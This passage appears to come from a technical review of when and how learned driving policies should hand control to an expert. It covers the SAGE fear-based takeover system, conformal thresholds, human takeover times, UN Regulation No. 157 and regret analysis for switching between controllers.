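Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, present a system called SAGE, which predicts danger a few steps ahead. An ensemble of networks forecasts the next state and the probability of a safety violation, such as a collision. The system combines this probability, ĉ, with a measure of the forecast's uncertainty, σ̂, into a number that Hu and colleagues call fear:

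F = β · ĉ + (1 − β) · σ̂,

where β, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of each part. The expert takes over when F exceeds a threshold, and then keeps control for a short period so that control does not flicker back and forth.

The threshold moves with a second signal, "curiosity", which is the difference between the predicted next state and the one that actually follows:

threshold = F_max − w · (F_max − F_min).

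The weight w rises with recent prediction errors. With F_max = 0.7 and F_min = 0.3, a fear of 0.5 triggers a takeover on a road where the forecasts keep failing and w is near 1, but not on a familiar road, where w is near 0.

Two features of this design can delay the takeover. A prediction error is known only after the next state arrives, so the first slip on ice can lower the threshold only for later steps. The uncertainty σ̂ is the average of the individual networks' predicted spreads, so it can stay small even when their predictions conflict. This happens, for example, if one network predicts that the car will end up two metres to the left and another predicts two metres to the right, both with small spreads.

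The forecast must also reach far enough ahead. At step 4 of the ten-step drive, the expert's last chance to brake, a two-step forecast detects the danger but a one-step forecast does not. Fear estimates the danger of carrying on, but a handoff rule for switched regret must also account for whether the expert could do better.

To evaluate SAGE, Hu and colleagues used 500 traffic scenes from Waymo's recordings, 400 for training and 100 for testing. They also made an adversarial version of each scene, in which other vehicles behave more dangerously, for instance by cutting in. The expert was a policy they had trained separately by reinforcement learning. The table gives results on the test scenes.

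| Driver | Collisions, normal scenes | Collisions, adversarial scenes | Success, adversarial scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.2% | 43.8% | 46.8% |
| TD3 | 20.6% | 46.6% | 44.0% |
| FNI-RL | 12.4% | 29.0% | 63.8% |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% | 79.6% |

SAC and TD3 are standard reinforcement-learning methods. FNI-RL also learns a signal of future danger, so the gap between it and SAGE suggests that the takeovers contribute something beyond the signal. But the two systems differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the takeovers.

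In another test, the learner trained for 1,000 episodes on one long route and then moved to a second route with different roads and traffic. Fear and the number of takeovers rose immediately after the change and fell as the learner adapted. The expert for the second route had already trained on that route.

Hu and colleagues also tested a small ground robot on four indoor courses, two of which had a moving obstacle. SAGE reached the goal in all 80 runs, 20 on each course. A conventional planner succeeded in every run on the two static courses, but in only 8 and 10 of 20 runs on the two with a moving obstacle. If we treat the four courses as one, 80 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3.7%, at 95% confidence. The robot moved at less than half a metre per second, so an expert has far more time to react than in a car on a road.

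Hu and colleagues warn that damaged sensors or very unusual scenes can distort the fear signal and make takeovers late or unnecessary. They present SAGE as reducing risk without guaranteeing safety. Other detectors, such as the one in *Guaranteeing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025), look for changes in the dynamics themselves. Goel and colleagues point out that this work does not rigorously bound the resulting regret either.

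### Lower collision rates and switched regret

The experiments differ in whether they measure the learner's collision rate after training or switched regret. A lower collision rate shows that the learner has improved, while switched regret concerns drives on which the expert takes over.

| Experiment | Who takes over | When | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues, lander | Neural-network controller | In the test itself | Full cost of the switched policy |
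| Neggatu and colleagues, robots and mazes | Cloned policy | In the test itself, step by step | Score for the full episode |
| Abouelazm and colleagues, junctions | Rule-based program | During training | Success of the trained driver |
| Hu and colleagues, Waymo scenes | Policy trained by reinforcement learning | During training | Collisions and success |
| Hu and colleagues, hidden pedestrian | Policy trained on human driving and corrections | During training | Time to collision, speed, smoothness |
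| Hu and colleagues, ground robot | Not stated | During repeated fine-tuning | Success in 20 runs per course |

The pedestrian test, in which a truck hides a pedestrian who steps into the road, has the closest link to human experts. Its expert is a policy trained with HG-DAgger, a method that learns from human demonstrations and corrections. But that policy is still a program, and it responds at the next step.

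Hu and colleagues also do not report how often the expert itself collides in the Waymo scenes, so their results lack the baseline needed to calculate regret. The learner may even have outperformed its expert. On one robot course, the expert stopped abruptly when an obstacle crossed its path, while the learner eventually learned to pass behind the obstacle.

An engineer could measure switched regret in a driving simulator without much difficulty by running each scene twice with the same starting conditions and random choices for the traffic, once with the expert driving throughout and once with the learner driving until it hands off to the expert. The average difference in total cost is the switched regret. With an automated expert, this takes only computing time.

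### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction replaces a hand-picked threshold with one that has a proven error rate. The method records the highest value of any alarm signal, such as the spread of an ensemble, on each of 99 drives in M held out from training, and sets the threshold at the 95th smallest of these values. If the next drive comes from the same distribution, its highest value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the threshold with probability at most 5%. The proof that a few validators are enough uses the same symmetry.

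This threshold controls false alarms per drive because it is based on the highest value on each drive, whereas a percentile of single-step values controls only false alarms per step. If one step in ten exceeds the threshold and the steps are independent, a drive of 20 steps has an 88% chance of at least one alarm. Neighbouring steps on a real drive are similar, so the true chance would be lower, but it could still be far above 10%.

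If the learner itself made the 99 drives, the conformal threshold guarantees completeness, meaning that the stopping rate in M stays within a set limit. An engineer could choose θ for SeqRejectron this way. With 30 calibration flights, the number the lander received from M, the method could certify a false-alarm rate no lower than 1 in 31, or 3.2%.

It does not ensure soundness, because the guarantee holds for any signal, even random numbers, which would cause few false alarms but detect nothing. To limit missed alarms in the same way, the engineer would need a sample of drives in N on which the learner made mistakes, and collecting that sample means letting the learner make those mistakes.

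Goel and colleagues list several extensions to changing conditions. Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) give more weight to calibration data that are more common in the new environment. This requires an estimate of how much more common those data are, and no weighting helps if the calibration and new environments share no states. Gibbs and Candès (2021) adjust the threshold as errors occur. This keeps the long-run error rate close to its target, but each correction comes after an error, and a single error on the road can cause a crash.

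### Firing too early and too late

Neggatu and colleagues report figures for both kinds of error, using the fallback unnecessarily and using it too rarely. Where the main policy was already good, unnecessary use of the fallback lowered scores only slightly. With medium-quality recordings, switching reduced the walker's score from 101.3 to 98.2 and the half-cheetah's from 65.0 to 62.9. On the hopper with expert recordings, the system used the fallback too rarely and scored 72.8 points lower than the fallback alone.

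A stronger penalty for uncertainty makes the fallback act more often, and the right strength varied with the data. When Neggatu and colleagues fixed the penalty factor at half its maximum for all recordings, the walker's score with expert recordings fell from 105.4 to 80.9, but the hopper's score with medium-quality recordings barely changed (102.7 compared with 101.8). A single threshold would therefore have been a poor choice, even within one family of simulated robots.

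When the learner must later drive alone, too much expert help during training can lower its success rate. Abouelazm and colleagues varied the share of training steps in which the expert could drive. In the densest traffic, the learner succeeded on 55.3% of runs when trained without an expert, 57.7% with a share of 25%, 60.7% with 50%, and only 47.1% with 75%. Ending a takeover early, once the learner's own action looked better than the expert's, raised the success rate at the 75% share from 47.1% to 59.3%.

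RoG-DAgger still provides the most direct evidence on late handoffs. The expert's plans often failed in the last second before takeover, even though the expert was a program that needed no time to react.

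## When the expert is a person: takeover time, attention and road rules

If the expert is a program, it can act at the step after a request. A person must notice the request, look up, work out what the traffic is doing and put hands and feet on the controls, all while the car keeps moving. The definition of the switched policy leaves out this interval, because π* acts from step τ on. With a human expert, we have to add the regret from the takeover, the process of resuming control.

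### The cost that a real takeover adds

Let V_τ(s_τ) again be the expert's cost-to-go at the handoff, and let W_τ(s_τ) be the expected cost from the same state when a real person takes over. W includes whatever happens before the person responds. The cost before τ is the same in both cases, so

actual regret = switched regret + E[W_τ(s_τ) − V_τ(s_τ)],

where the last difference is zero on drives without a handoff. Goel and colleagues have no such term, but it follows directly from splitting the cost of a drive at τ. The state s_τ must now describe the driver as well as the car, because a driver who is reading and one who is watching the road will handle the same car differently. The term also covers differences in skill, for instance when the person at the wheel drives worse than the people in the footage from N.

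Every action after τ has an excess cost, Q_h(s_h, a_h) − V_h(s_h), whoever chooses it, and the takeover term is the expected sum of these excess costs from τ to the end of the drive. The sum can be large even when each excess cost is small. At ten decisions a second, a driver who steers unsteadily for 40 seconds makes 400 imperfect choices, and an average excess cost of 0.001 per choice would add 0.4 to the cost of the drive.

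In the ten-step drive, suppose the car requests a takeover at step 4 and stays fast for one more step before the driver responds. With an instant takeover, the expert's cost-to-go was 0.9. With the delay, the car crashes and the cost-to-go is 6.0. The takeover term is the difference, 5.1, which raises the regret from −0.1 to +5.0.

The table gives the actual regret for other requests and delays. The car stays fast until the driver responds, and the driver then acts as the expert would.

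| Request at step | No delay | One-step delay | Two-step delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.1 | +5.0 |
| 4 | −0.1 | +5.0 | +5.0 |

If h* is the last step at which the expert can still save the car, and the takeover lasts D steps, the request must come by step h* − D. In this example h* is 4, so a driver who needs one step to take over must get the request by step 3.

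Real takeover delays vary, and the slow ones matter most. Suppose the driver usually needs one step to take over but needs two with probability q. The expected regret is −0.1 + 5.1q for a request at step 3 and −0.1q for a request at step 2. The earlier request is better once q exceeds about 2%, even though at that threshold the later one is still better on about 98% of drives.

SeqRejectron gives no lead time, because it stops at the step where a validator first disagrees with the base policy. If the learner keeps driving during the takeover, it acts in the states that the rule should keep it out of. An engineer could use a stricter test on the films from N and count a stop as late unless it comes D steps before the rival's first disagreement. But the proof that a few validators are enough no longer holds under this test. If the rival and all the validators first disagree with π₀ at the same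 step, the stop is in time by the old test but D steps late by the new one. A road that looks ordinary until the snowy bend comes into view may offer no earlier sign that any rule could use.

The new term also adds regret for handoffs in N. The theory lets the learner stop there as often as it needs to, because an expert that takes over instantly loses nothing when it starts from a state on its own path, but a person may lose something at every takeover. If the learner hands over on 60% of drives and the average takeover adds 1% of C_max, the regret grows by 0.6% of C_max even if every stop is in time.

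### How quickly drivers respond

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the time from the request, or from the event that calls for action, until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. The 520 average times from these experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels 85 metres in that mean time.

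Some of the experiments compared two conditions directly, and the average differences show what slows drivers down:

| Change in conditions | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s |
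| Looking at a display without holding it | +0.29 s |
| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound instead of a purely visual signal | −1.41 s |

The rows for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and sound rest on five or fewer experiments each.

The time budget is the time between the request and the point where the automation reaches its limit, such as a collision or the end of the lane markings. Drivers with a larger time budget take longer to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues explain that these drivers can act faster but have less reason to. A driver with time to spare checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat first. An engineer therefore cannot treat D as a fixed property of the driver, because it changes with the time budget the system gives.

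Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, measured how long drivers take to resume control when there is no emergency. Twenty-six people drove a simulator on a motorway at 70 miles per hour, either monitoring the automation or reading a newspaper. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, and reading made them slower and more variable, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At that speed, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. The slowest driver may have been able to respond sooner, since nothing on the road required it, but a system that needs the driver to take over within ten seconds cannot rely on a non-urgent request.

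Most of the evidence underestimates how long the slowest drivers take to respond. When a collision ends a trial, longer response times go unrecorded, and reported averages often leave out drivers who never reacted. Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues note that crashes come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and decline to derive a safe time budget from their averages.

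Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles to find out how long the budget should be. They split it into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer.

The buffer is the time left for the manoeuvre once the driver has begun to steer or brake. Across the experiments compared, recommended time budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. The average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer 6.00 seconds, so more than two thirds of the budget came after the driver's first action. The common choice of 7 seconds is open to question because some experiments found that drivers still knew too little about the traffic around them.

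If the time budget is much longer, drivers may see no reason for the early request, take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore want a system to predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer that suits the situation. They leave open how large the buffer should be. If the predicted time is too short for a slow driver, the problem in the ten-step drive would recur.

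### From the first touch to steady steering

A driver's first movement of the wheel is weak evidence that the car is under control. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* timed the driver's response and the recovery of control separately in 540 takeovers. Drivers took 3.12 seconds on average, and at most 5.55 seconds, to press the takeover button. They then took another 3.89 seconds on average, and up to 21.20 seconds, to regain control of the vehicle. Most of the variation came in this second stage, which had a standard deviation of 2.81 seconds, compared with 0.62 seconds for the first.

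Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, observed drivers for a minute after the automation switched off. They used a motion-based simulator at the University of Leeds and reported results for 37 experienced drivers on a three-lane motorway with gentle curves. In one drive the automation switched off every six minutes, and in another it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds.

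For about the first ten seconds after taking over, drivers hardly corrected the steering. Then the number of corrections and the sideways movement in the lane rose sharply, and both settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. The car could go straight for a while without much help because the automation had left it in the middle of its lane on an easy road. Steering so little for the first ten seconds would be dangerous at the entrance to a sharp bend.

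Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, found a much faster recovery. Fifteen drivers took over in a simulator and steered round an obstacle. They had almost no control over the steering in the first second, overcorrected from the second to the sixth, and then became steadier. This was an emergency manoeuvre that took only seconds, whereas Merat and colleagues measured how long ordinary lane keeping took to settle. Neither recovery time applies directly to other roads, but in both studies there was a period when the driver was acting and the car was not yet moving as the expert would move it.

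*Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* combines the stages into a test that a car can run before requesting a takeover. The available time is the distance to the hazard minus the smallest safe distance, all divided by the speed. It must be at least as long as the driver needs to react, take hold of the controls and stabilise the car. If it is shorter, the system strengthens its warning and simultaneously starts to brake or avoid the hazard on its own.

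The test fails without warning when the dynamics change. Take the stationary lorry from the earlier example, now 200 metres ahead of a car at 20 metres per second. The car still needs 25 metres to stop on a dry road and 100 metres on snow, which leaves 8.75 and 5 seconds for the takeover. A driver with the average times from the 540 takeovers needs 7.0 seconds in total, which is enough on the dry road. On snow, the driver starts to brake with 60 metres left and hits the lorry. A system that still used the braking distance from M would approve the handoff.

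### What the driver misses while the car drives

A driver who looks up from a phone has to rebuild situation awareness, the knowledge of what is around the car, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In the experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, drivers scanned the road and the mirrors before they fixed their eyes on one area and began to steer. When they had less time to take over, they scanned more briefly. Some chose a lane before they had understood the situation, then had to revise the choice while steering.

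The results from Leeds show how much the timing of a handover matters. Drivers who could expect a regular switch-off kept their eyes on the road more steadily afterwards. When the automation switched off because they had looked away, their gaze wandered for up to 40 seconds. This trigger handed over control when the expert was least prepared. By the third such switch-off, about half the drivers had learned to keep looking ahead, but that gives up the freedom that makes the automation attractive.

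People also differ in how well they take over. *Highly automated driving*, a study of collisions during takeovers, found that working memory was the best predictor of success, ahead of hand-eye coordination and driving experience. Drivers who were better at holding back a response were more likely to crash.

Lack of practice makes the task harder still. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes over the routine work that would keep operators' skills up and leaves them the rare situations that demand the most skill. Completeness adds to this problem, because a learner that almost never hands over on ordinary roads gives its driver almost no practice, and the driver's first real takeover may come in a blizzard. The one-second difference between first and second takeovers hints at the size of the effect, but both took place within the same experiment,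 so we can learn little from it about skills that fade over months.

An engineer could schedule practice takeovers on easy roads, where W − V is close to zero. Each one would count toward the stopping rate in M, so the limit on that rate would have to allow for them.

### Handoffs that came too late, and one that did not

In 2022 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, summarised 16 crashes in which Teslas had struck emergency or road-maintenance vehicles while using Autopilot. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road throughout. On average it gave up control less than one second before the impact. Few drivers can brake or swerve effectively in that time, so the state at the handoff was in most cases unrecoverable for a human expert.

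The situation had been recoverable a little earlier. In the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible for about eight seconds on average, long enough for an attentive driver to slow down or change lanes. Stopped regret would again leave out the crash, because it happened after τ. NHTSA's crash-reporting order avoids this omission by covering any reportable crash in which the system was active within 30 seconds before the impact.

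Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, describe two crashes from 2022 in which Level 2 systems issued no takeover request. In one, the car turned onto a curved motorway exit without slowing down, and the assistance then switched off silently. The driver swerved only just before the car hit the guardrail. Braking when the assistance switched off might have prevented the crash, depending on the car's speed and distance from the guardrail at that moment.

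In the other, the car hit a construction vehicle on a straight, lit expressway with a clear view. At 80 kilometres per hour, a driver who responds after 2.72 seconds and brakes hard on a dry road stops within about 91 metres. The cones, signs and tail lights should have been visible from further away, so the state was probably recoverable until shortly before the crash, but the system did not use that time.

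Li and colleagues rebuilt both situations on a test track with cars from two manufacturers. Neither car requested a takeover in any run, but some runs produced a warning, which the researchers treated as the request. They concluded that a driver needs at least 4.12 seconds to take over braking and 1.87 seconds to take over steering. The test conditions were favourable for a takeover, because the two drivers were experienced, knew the procedure and were there to supervise the system.

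Air France flight 447 is the opposite case, a handoff from a recoverable state that still ended in a crash. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the Airbus's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and left the two co-pilots flying a plane in steady cruise at about 35,000 feet. Holding roughly the existing pitch and engine thrust would have kept it flying until the airspeed readings returned about a minute later. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The plane climbed, stalled and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the handoff, killing all 228 people on board.

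The French investigators' final report (BEA, 2012) found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly the aircraft manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. V was small at τ, and W was very large. An earlier trigger could not have given the crew more time than they already had, and this handoff would count as a success under a theory that treats the pilot as π*.

### The driver's duties at Level 3 and UN Regulation No. 157

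At SAE Level 3, the system monitors the road and the driver may do something else, but must stay ready to take over on request. UN Regulation No. 157, which the United Nations' vehicle-standards forum WP.29 adopted in 2020, sets requirements for this arrangement in cars that keep their lane automatically on motorway-type roads. It calls the request a transition demand.

The system keeps driving while the demand is active, and it must make the warning more urgent within four seconds. If the driver has not taken over after ten seconds, the car may begin a minimum-risk manoeuvre, in which it switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. It may begin sooner if the car has a severe fault. If a collision is imminent, the system carries out a separate emergency manoeuvre without waiting for the driver.

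The regulation applies a strict version of the lead-time rule to events the system knows about in advance, such as the end of the motorway. The system must demand a takeover early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. At 60 kilometres per hour, the original speed limit for these systems, ten seconds of driving followed by a stop at 4 m/s² takes about 200 metres. At 130 kilometres per hour, which a later amendment allowed, it takes about 520 metres.

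The worst case therefore doesn't depend on the slowest driver. After ten seconds, the car becomes the fallback, like the trusted controller in the Simplex architecture. The last recoverable step h* is then the last one from which the car can still stop by itself, and D in the rule is ten seconds, with no time added for the driver. Unplanned events don't have this margin, because the system can only issue the demand when it detects the problem. For a patch of ice, that may be after the car has started to slide.

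### When the car stops by itself

A Level 3 drive can thus end in two ways. Let r be the probability that the driver does not respond in time, W the cost when the driver does, and F the cost that follows an automatic stop. With all three measured from the handoff state, the expected cost after τ is

(1 − r) · W + r · F.

The first branch needs switched regret and the takeover term, while stopped regret is enough for the second only if F is close to zero. Since the system cannot predict which branch a drive will take, an engineer has to include both. F also has to cover the risk to everyone else on the road, as well as to the passengers.

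F is large in the same conditions that lead a learner to stop. Suppose the car halts in its lane during a blizzard, and the next car follows at 20 metres per second with 60 metres of visibility. Its driver takes a second to react and then needs 100 metres to brake on the snow, for a total of 120 metres, so the second car would still be travelling at about 15 metres per second when it reached the first. Driving on slowly might be safer than stopping, although it leaves the learner in control in a state it has not learned to handle. Like any other action, stopping has consequences that depend on the dynamics of N. A rule that avoids the learner's mistakes by stopping therefore needs a second controller that has been shown separately to stop safely in N.

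### Cars without a driver to take over

On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation covers vehicle types including passenger cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules. The final text numbered the regulation 185 and amended its requirements for fallback and data recording. The Council of the EU had listed No. 157 among the older regulations that the same session might amend.

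WP.29 prepared a Global Technical Regulation alongside it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), this second text requires manufacturers to:

- run a safety management system;
- test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads;
- document a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system can perform the whole driving task safely;
- monitor and report on the vehicles after they enter service.

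UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) presents the shared requirements as a way to avoid a patchwork of national rules. The FIA, the international motoring federation, warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* against reading them as a final validation of the technology.

A safety case of this kind for a learned handoff rule requires evidence that the theorems do not provide. A manufacturer would have to show that the expert drives safely enough, and also show what happens after τ, including how often the fallback fails and where the cars stop.

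In a driverless taxi, nobody on board can take the wheel, but a person elsewhere may help. When a Waymo car requests confirmation at a dark traffic light, for example, the person answers a question about what the car may do, and the car does the driving. If the car is waiting at a standstill before the junction, a reply after 20 seconds need not lead to a crash, whereas a driver who took 20 seconds to respond at 70 miles per hour would have covered more than 600 metres.

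The wait still holds up the traffic behind, and the disruption grows when many cars request help at once, as they did in the San Francisco blackout. The takeover time D then rises just when the environment changes for the whole fleet, so the delays an operator measures on ordinary days are a poor guide to the lead time it needs.

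## Charging for the expert's time and switching more than once

The switched policy of Goel, Pei and Wang leaves out the cost of the expert's time and the option to return control to the autonomous system. A fleet operator pays for every minute that an expert drives, and an expert who takes over at a snowy bend may want to give control back once the road is clear.

### What a price on expert time changes

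Suppose each step that the expert drives adds a fee λ to the cost. The switched policy pays the fee on H + 1 − τ steps and the expert alone pays it on all H, so

priced regret = switched regret − λ · E[τ − 1].

By the identity for switched regret, each learner action now adds Q_h − V_h − λ to the regret instead of Q_h − V_h. A learner action therefore lowers the regret if the harm it is expected to do, with the expert in control from the next step on, is smaller than the fee λ.

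The table adds two fees to the ten-step drive.

| Handoff step | Steps driven by the expert | Total cost, no fee | Total cost, fee of 0.1 | Total cost, fee of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 12.0 |
| Never | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

A small fee breaks the tie between steps 1 and 3 and leaves step 4 the best choice. With a fee of 1, the lowest-cost option is never to hand over and to let the car crash. The best choice changes at a fee of about 0.73, where seven steps of expert driving cost as much as the 5.1 they save. Without a fee, step 4 is best whether the crash costs 6 or 600. With a fee, the exact cost of a crash matters, and an operator who sets it too low will get a rule that lets the car crash to avoid the expert's fee.

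### Choosing the handoff point in advance

Rayan and Tewari (2025), in *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, build such a fee into the training of the handoff rule. Their predictor produces a sequence of H outputs, such as the words of a summary, and an expert can complete the sequence from any point. A rejector r reads the input x and picks the position j from which the expert takes over. Position 1 gives the expert the whole task, and position H+1 gives it nothing. The loss for choosing j is

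l(y, ŷ_{<j}) + c̃_j(x, ŷ_{<j}, y),

where y is the correct sequence and ŷ_{<j} is what the predictor produced before position j. The first term covers the predictor's errors. The second is the cost of using the expert, which can combine the expert's own errors with a fee that rises with the number of outputs left to it. For a drive, these would be the learner's cost L and the expert's cost T plus the fee. Because the second term depends on ŷ_{<j}, the loss includes the damage from a bad start that the expert has to work with.

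This loss jumps whenever the rejector changes its choice, which makes it hard to minimise directly. Rayan and Tewari train a score for each position with an ordinary classification loss, such as cross-entropy, giving more weight to positions with a lower total cost. They prove that, for a given predictor, if this substitute loss approaches its lowest possible value, the original loss does too. With n training examples, the part of the error bound that depends on the confidence level shrinks as 1/√n. The bound grows with the number of possible handoff positions. In their experiments, a rejector that could choose any position did not perform best.

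They tested the method on two tasks. In the first, a neural network starts a round trip through 50 cities and an optimisation program completes it, keeping the cities already chosen. In the second, a small language model starts a one-sentence news summary and a larger one finishes it. They plotted loss against the number of outputs left to the expert and compared the area under each method's curve with that of a rejector that defers at random. On the tours, the learned one-time rejector improved on random deferral by 11.5%, while the best method that defers either the whole tour or none of it improved by 6.2%. Handing over where the network was least confident did worse than random (−4.4%). That position may come after the choices that spoiled the tour, or so early that the expert has to do nearly everything.

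On the summaries, the gain from one-time deferral was 2.4% with a standard deviation of 4.0 over five runs, so it could be noise. A second kind of rejector, which decides again at every word and can return control to the small model after a single word, gained 7.6%. A perfect rejector would have gained 15.5%.

The guarantees assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution, so they don't cover a dynamics shift. Training also requires the expert's completion from every permitted position. For a car, this would mean repeatedly letting the learner drive to each possible handoff point in N and having the expert take over there. The one-time rejector uses only the input and fixes the handoff point before the first output. In a car, that point would be set before the trip and couldn't change if snow appeared on the way.

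### A two-layer model for switching back and forth

In the ten-step drive, the best single handoff leaves the expert in control for seven steps, although the expert is needed for only two. Suppose the road is straight after the bend. If the expert brakes at step 4, takes the bend at step 5 and then returns control, the learner can drive the last five steps fast without adding to the total. The total before fees falls from 0.9 to 0.4, and the expert's fee applies to two steps instead of seven. But control now switches twice, so if each switch adds x, returning control is worthwhile only when x is below 0.5 + 5λ.

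Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, model this trade-off as a decision process with two layers. Each step runs as follows:

1. The upper layer looks at the state and at who was in control a moment ago, and picks who acts now.
2. The chosen driver, human or machine, picks an action according to its own policy.
3. The dynamics produce the next state.

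The total cost of an episode is the sum of three costs over all its steps: the ordinary cost of each action, a cost for whichever driver is in control, and a cost for each change of driver. The last represents the mental effort a person needs to take over.

The upper layer is given the costs but not the drivers' policies or the dynamics, which it learns over many episodes. Before each episode, it assumes the most favourable policies and dynamics that are still statistically compatible with the records, then works backwards from the last step to find the lowest-cost way to switch. This optimism leads it to try drivers it has little data on.

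Regret here is the extra cost compared with the best possible switching policy. Leaving the expert in control throughout is one switching policy among many, so this is at least as strict as a comparison with the expert alone. In the ten-step drive without fees, a learner that hands over at step 1 has zero regret against the expert and 0.6 against the best switching pattern just described. The total regret of Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues' algorithm after K episodes is, with high probability and up to constants and logarithms, at most

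H · √(|S||A||D| · KH) + H · |S| · √(|A| · KH),

where |S|, |A| and |D| are the numbers of states, actions and drivers. Total regret grows with the square root of K, so the average per episode shrinks towards zero.

The test is a simulated three-lane road divided into cells of clear road, grass, stones or cars, with penalties of 0, 2, 4 and 10 for driving over them. In heavy traffic, 20% of the cells hold cars, and the average penalty across all cells is 2.8, compared with 0.8 without traffic. The machine trained on the road without traffic and drives nearly perfectly there. The "human" is a program that estimates the penalties of the three cells ahead, with random errors, and steers for the lowest, which makes it the better driver in traffic.

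Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues found that, across 20,000 episodes of ten steps each, the algorithm learned to use the machine on empty roads and the human in traffic. Its average regret kept falling, while either driver alone accumulated regret at a constant rate. A standard reinforcement-learning method did about as well with one human and one machine. The two-layer structure helped when there were ten different humans on similar roads, because what the algorithm learned about the dynamics with one human also applied to the others. The part of the bound that covers learning the dynamics is only √10 (about 3.2) times as large for ten teams as for one.

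The guarantee is of little use at this scale. The sensors distinguish about 1,875 states, so with all constants set to 1 and the logarithms dropped, the bound on total regret over 20,000 episodes is about 15 million. The worst possible driving would incur a total penalty of only 2 million over the same episodes. The bound would fall below the worst-case total for the same number of episodes only after more than a million episodes.

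The model also assumes that people drive the same way no matter how often control switches, which Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues admit is often false. A fixed charge per switch cannot reproduce the takeover cost W − V, because that cost depends on the state of the car at the handoff. The algorithm also learns by trying out drivers, which can lead to crashes, and assumes that a crash has no effect on the next episode.

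### Switching too fast

Two controllers that each keep a system stable can make it unstable when they alternate. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (Nakamura, Ito and Ishii, 2026) gives an example with two state variables. Either controller alone brings any deviation back to zero. If they take turns at every step, multiplying out the matrices shows that the deviation grows by about 18% every two steps, so it is five times as large after 20 steps.

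The reason is that a stable controller may let a deviation grow for a while before it shrinks. Suppose that t steps after a controller takes over, and without outside disturbances, the deviation is at most κρ^t times what it was at the switch, with κ above 1 and ρ below 1. The factor κ allows for the initial growth, and a system that switches at every step can incur this growth again and again without reaching the decay. A minimum dwell time prevents this by making each controller stay in charge for at least d steps. From one switch to the next, the deviation changes by a factor of at most κρ^d, which is below 1 if

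d > ln κ / ln(1/ρ).

In the example, κ is 5.2 and ρ is 0.78, so seven steps are enough. Nakamura and colleagues prove that the state then also stays bounded under bounded disturbances. In a simulation with costs that favoured frequent switching between the two controllers, removing the dwell time led to much larger deviations and higher regret.

A lock on every switch would keep the expert out for seven steps if the learner had just regained control when the snowy bend appeared. By the same inequality, this delay can be avoided by letting the learner hand over at any time but making the expert stay for at least 13 steps, as with the commitment periods at simulated junctions. Even if the learner drives for only one step in between, each full cycle multiplies the deviation by at most κ²ρ¹⁴, or about 0.83.

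All this assumes that every controller is stable by itself, but a policy that learned on dry roads may not be stable on ice. In *Online switching control with stability and regret guarantees*, Li, Preiss and colleagues (2023) allow unstable candidates as long as at least one is stable. Their algorithm permanently drops a controller as soon as the state exceeds the limit that would hold under a stable one. Trying several controllers without the required stability in a row can push the state very far off course, which in a car would mean leaving the road long before the trials ended. The regret bound therefore contains a term that grows exponentially with the number of such controllers.

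### Asking for help where mistakes are permanent

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) studies a learner that cannot restart. She defines a trap as a state that permanently lowers what the learner can achieve, much like an unrecoverable state. Most learning algorithms with regret bounds either assume that there are no traps or restart after each episode. Many of them eventually enter every trap they find, because they keep trying new actions.

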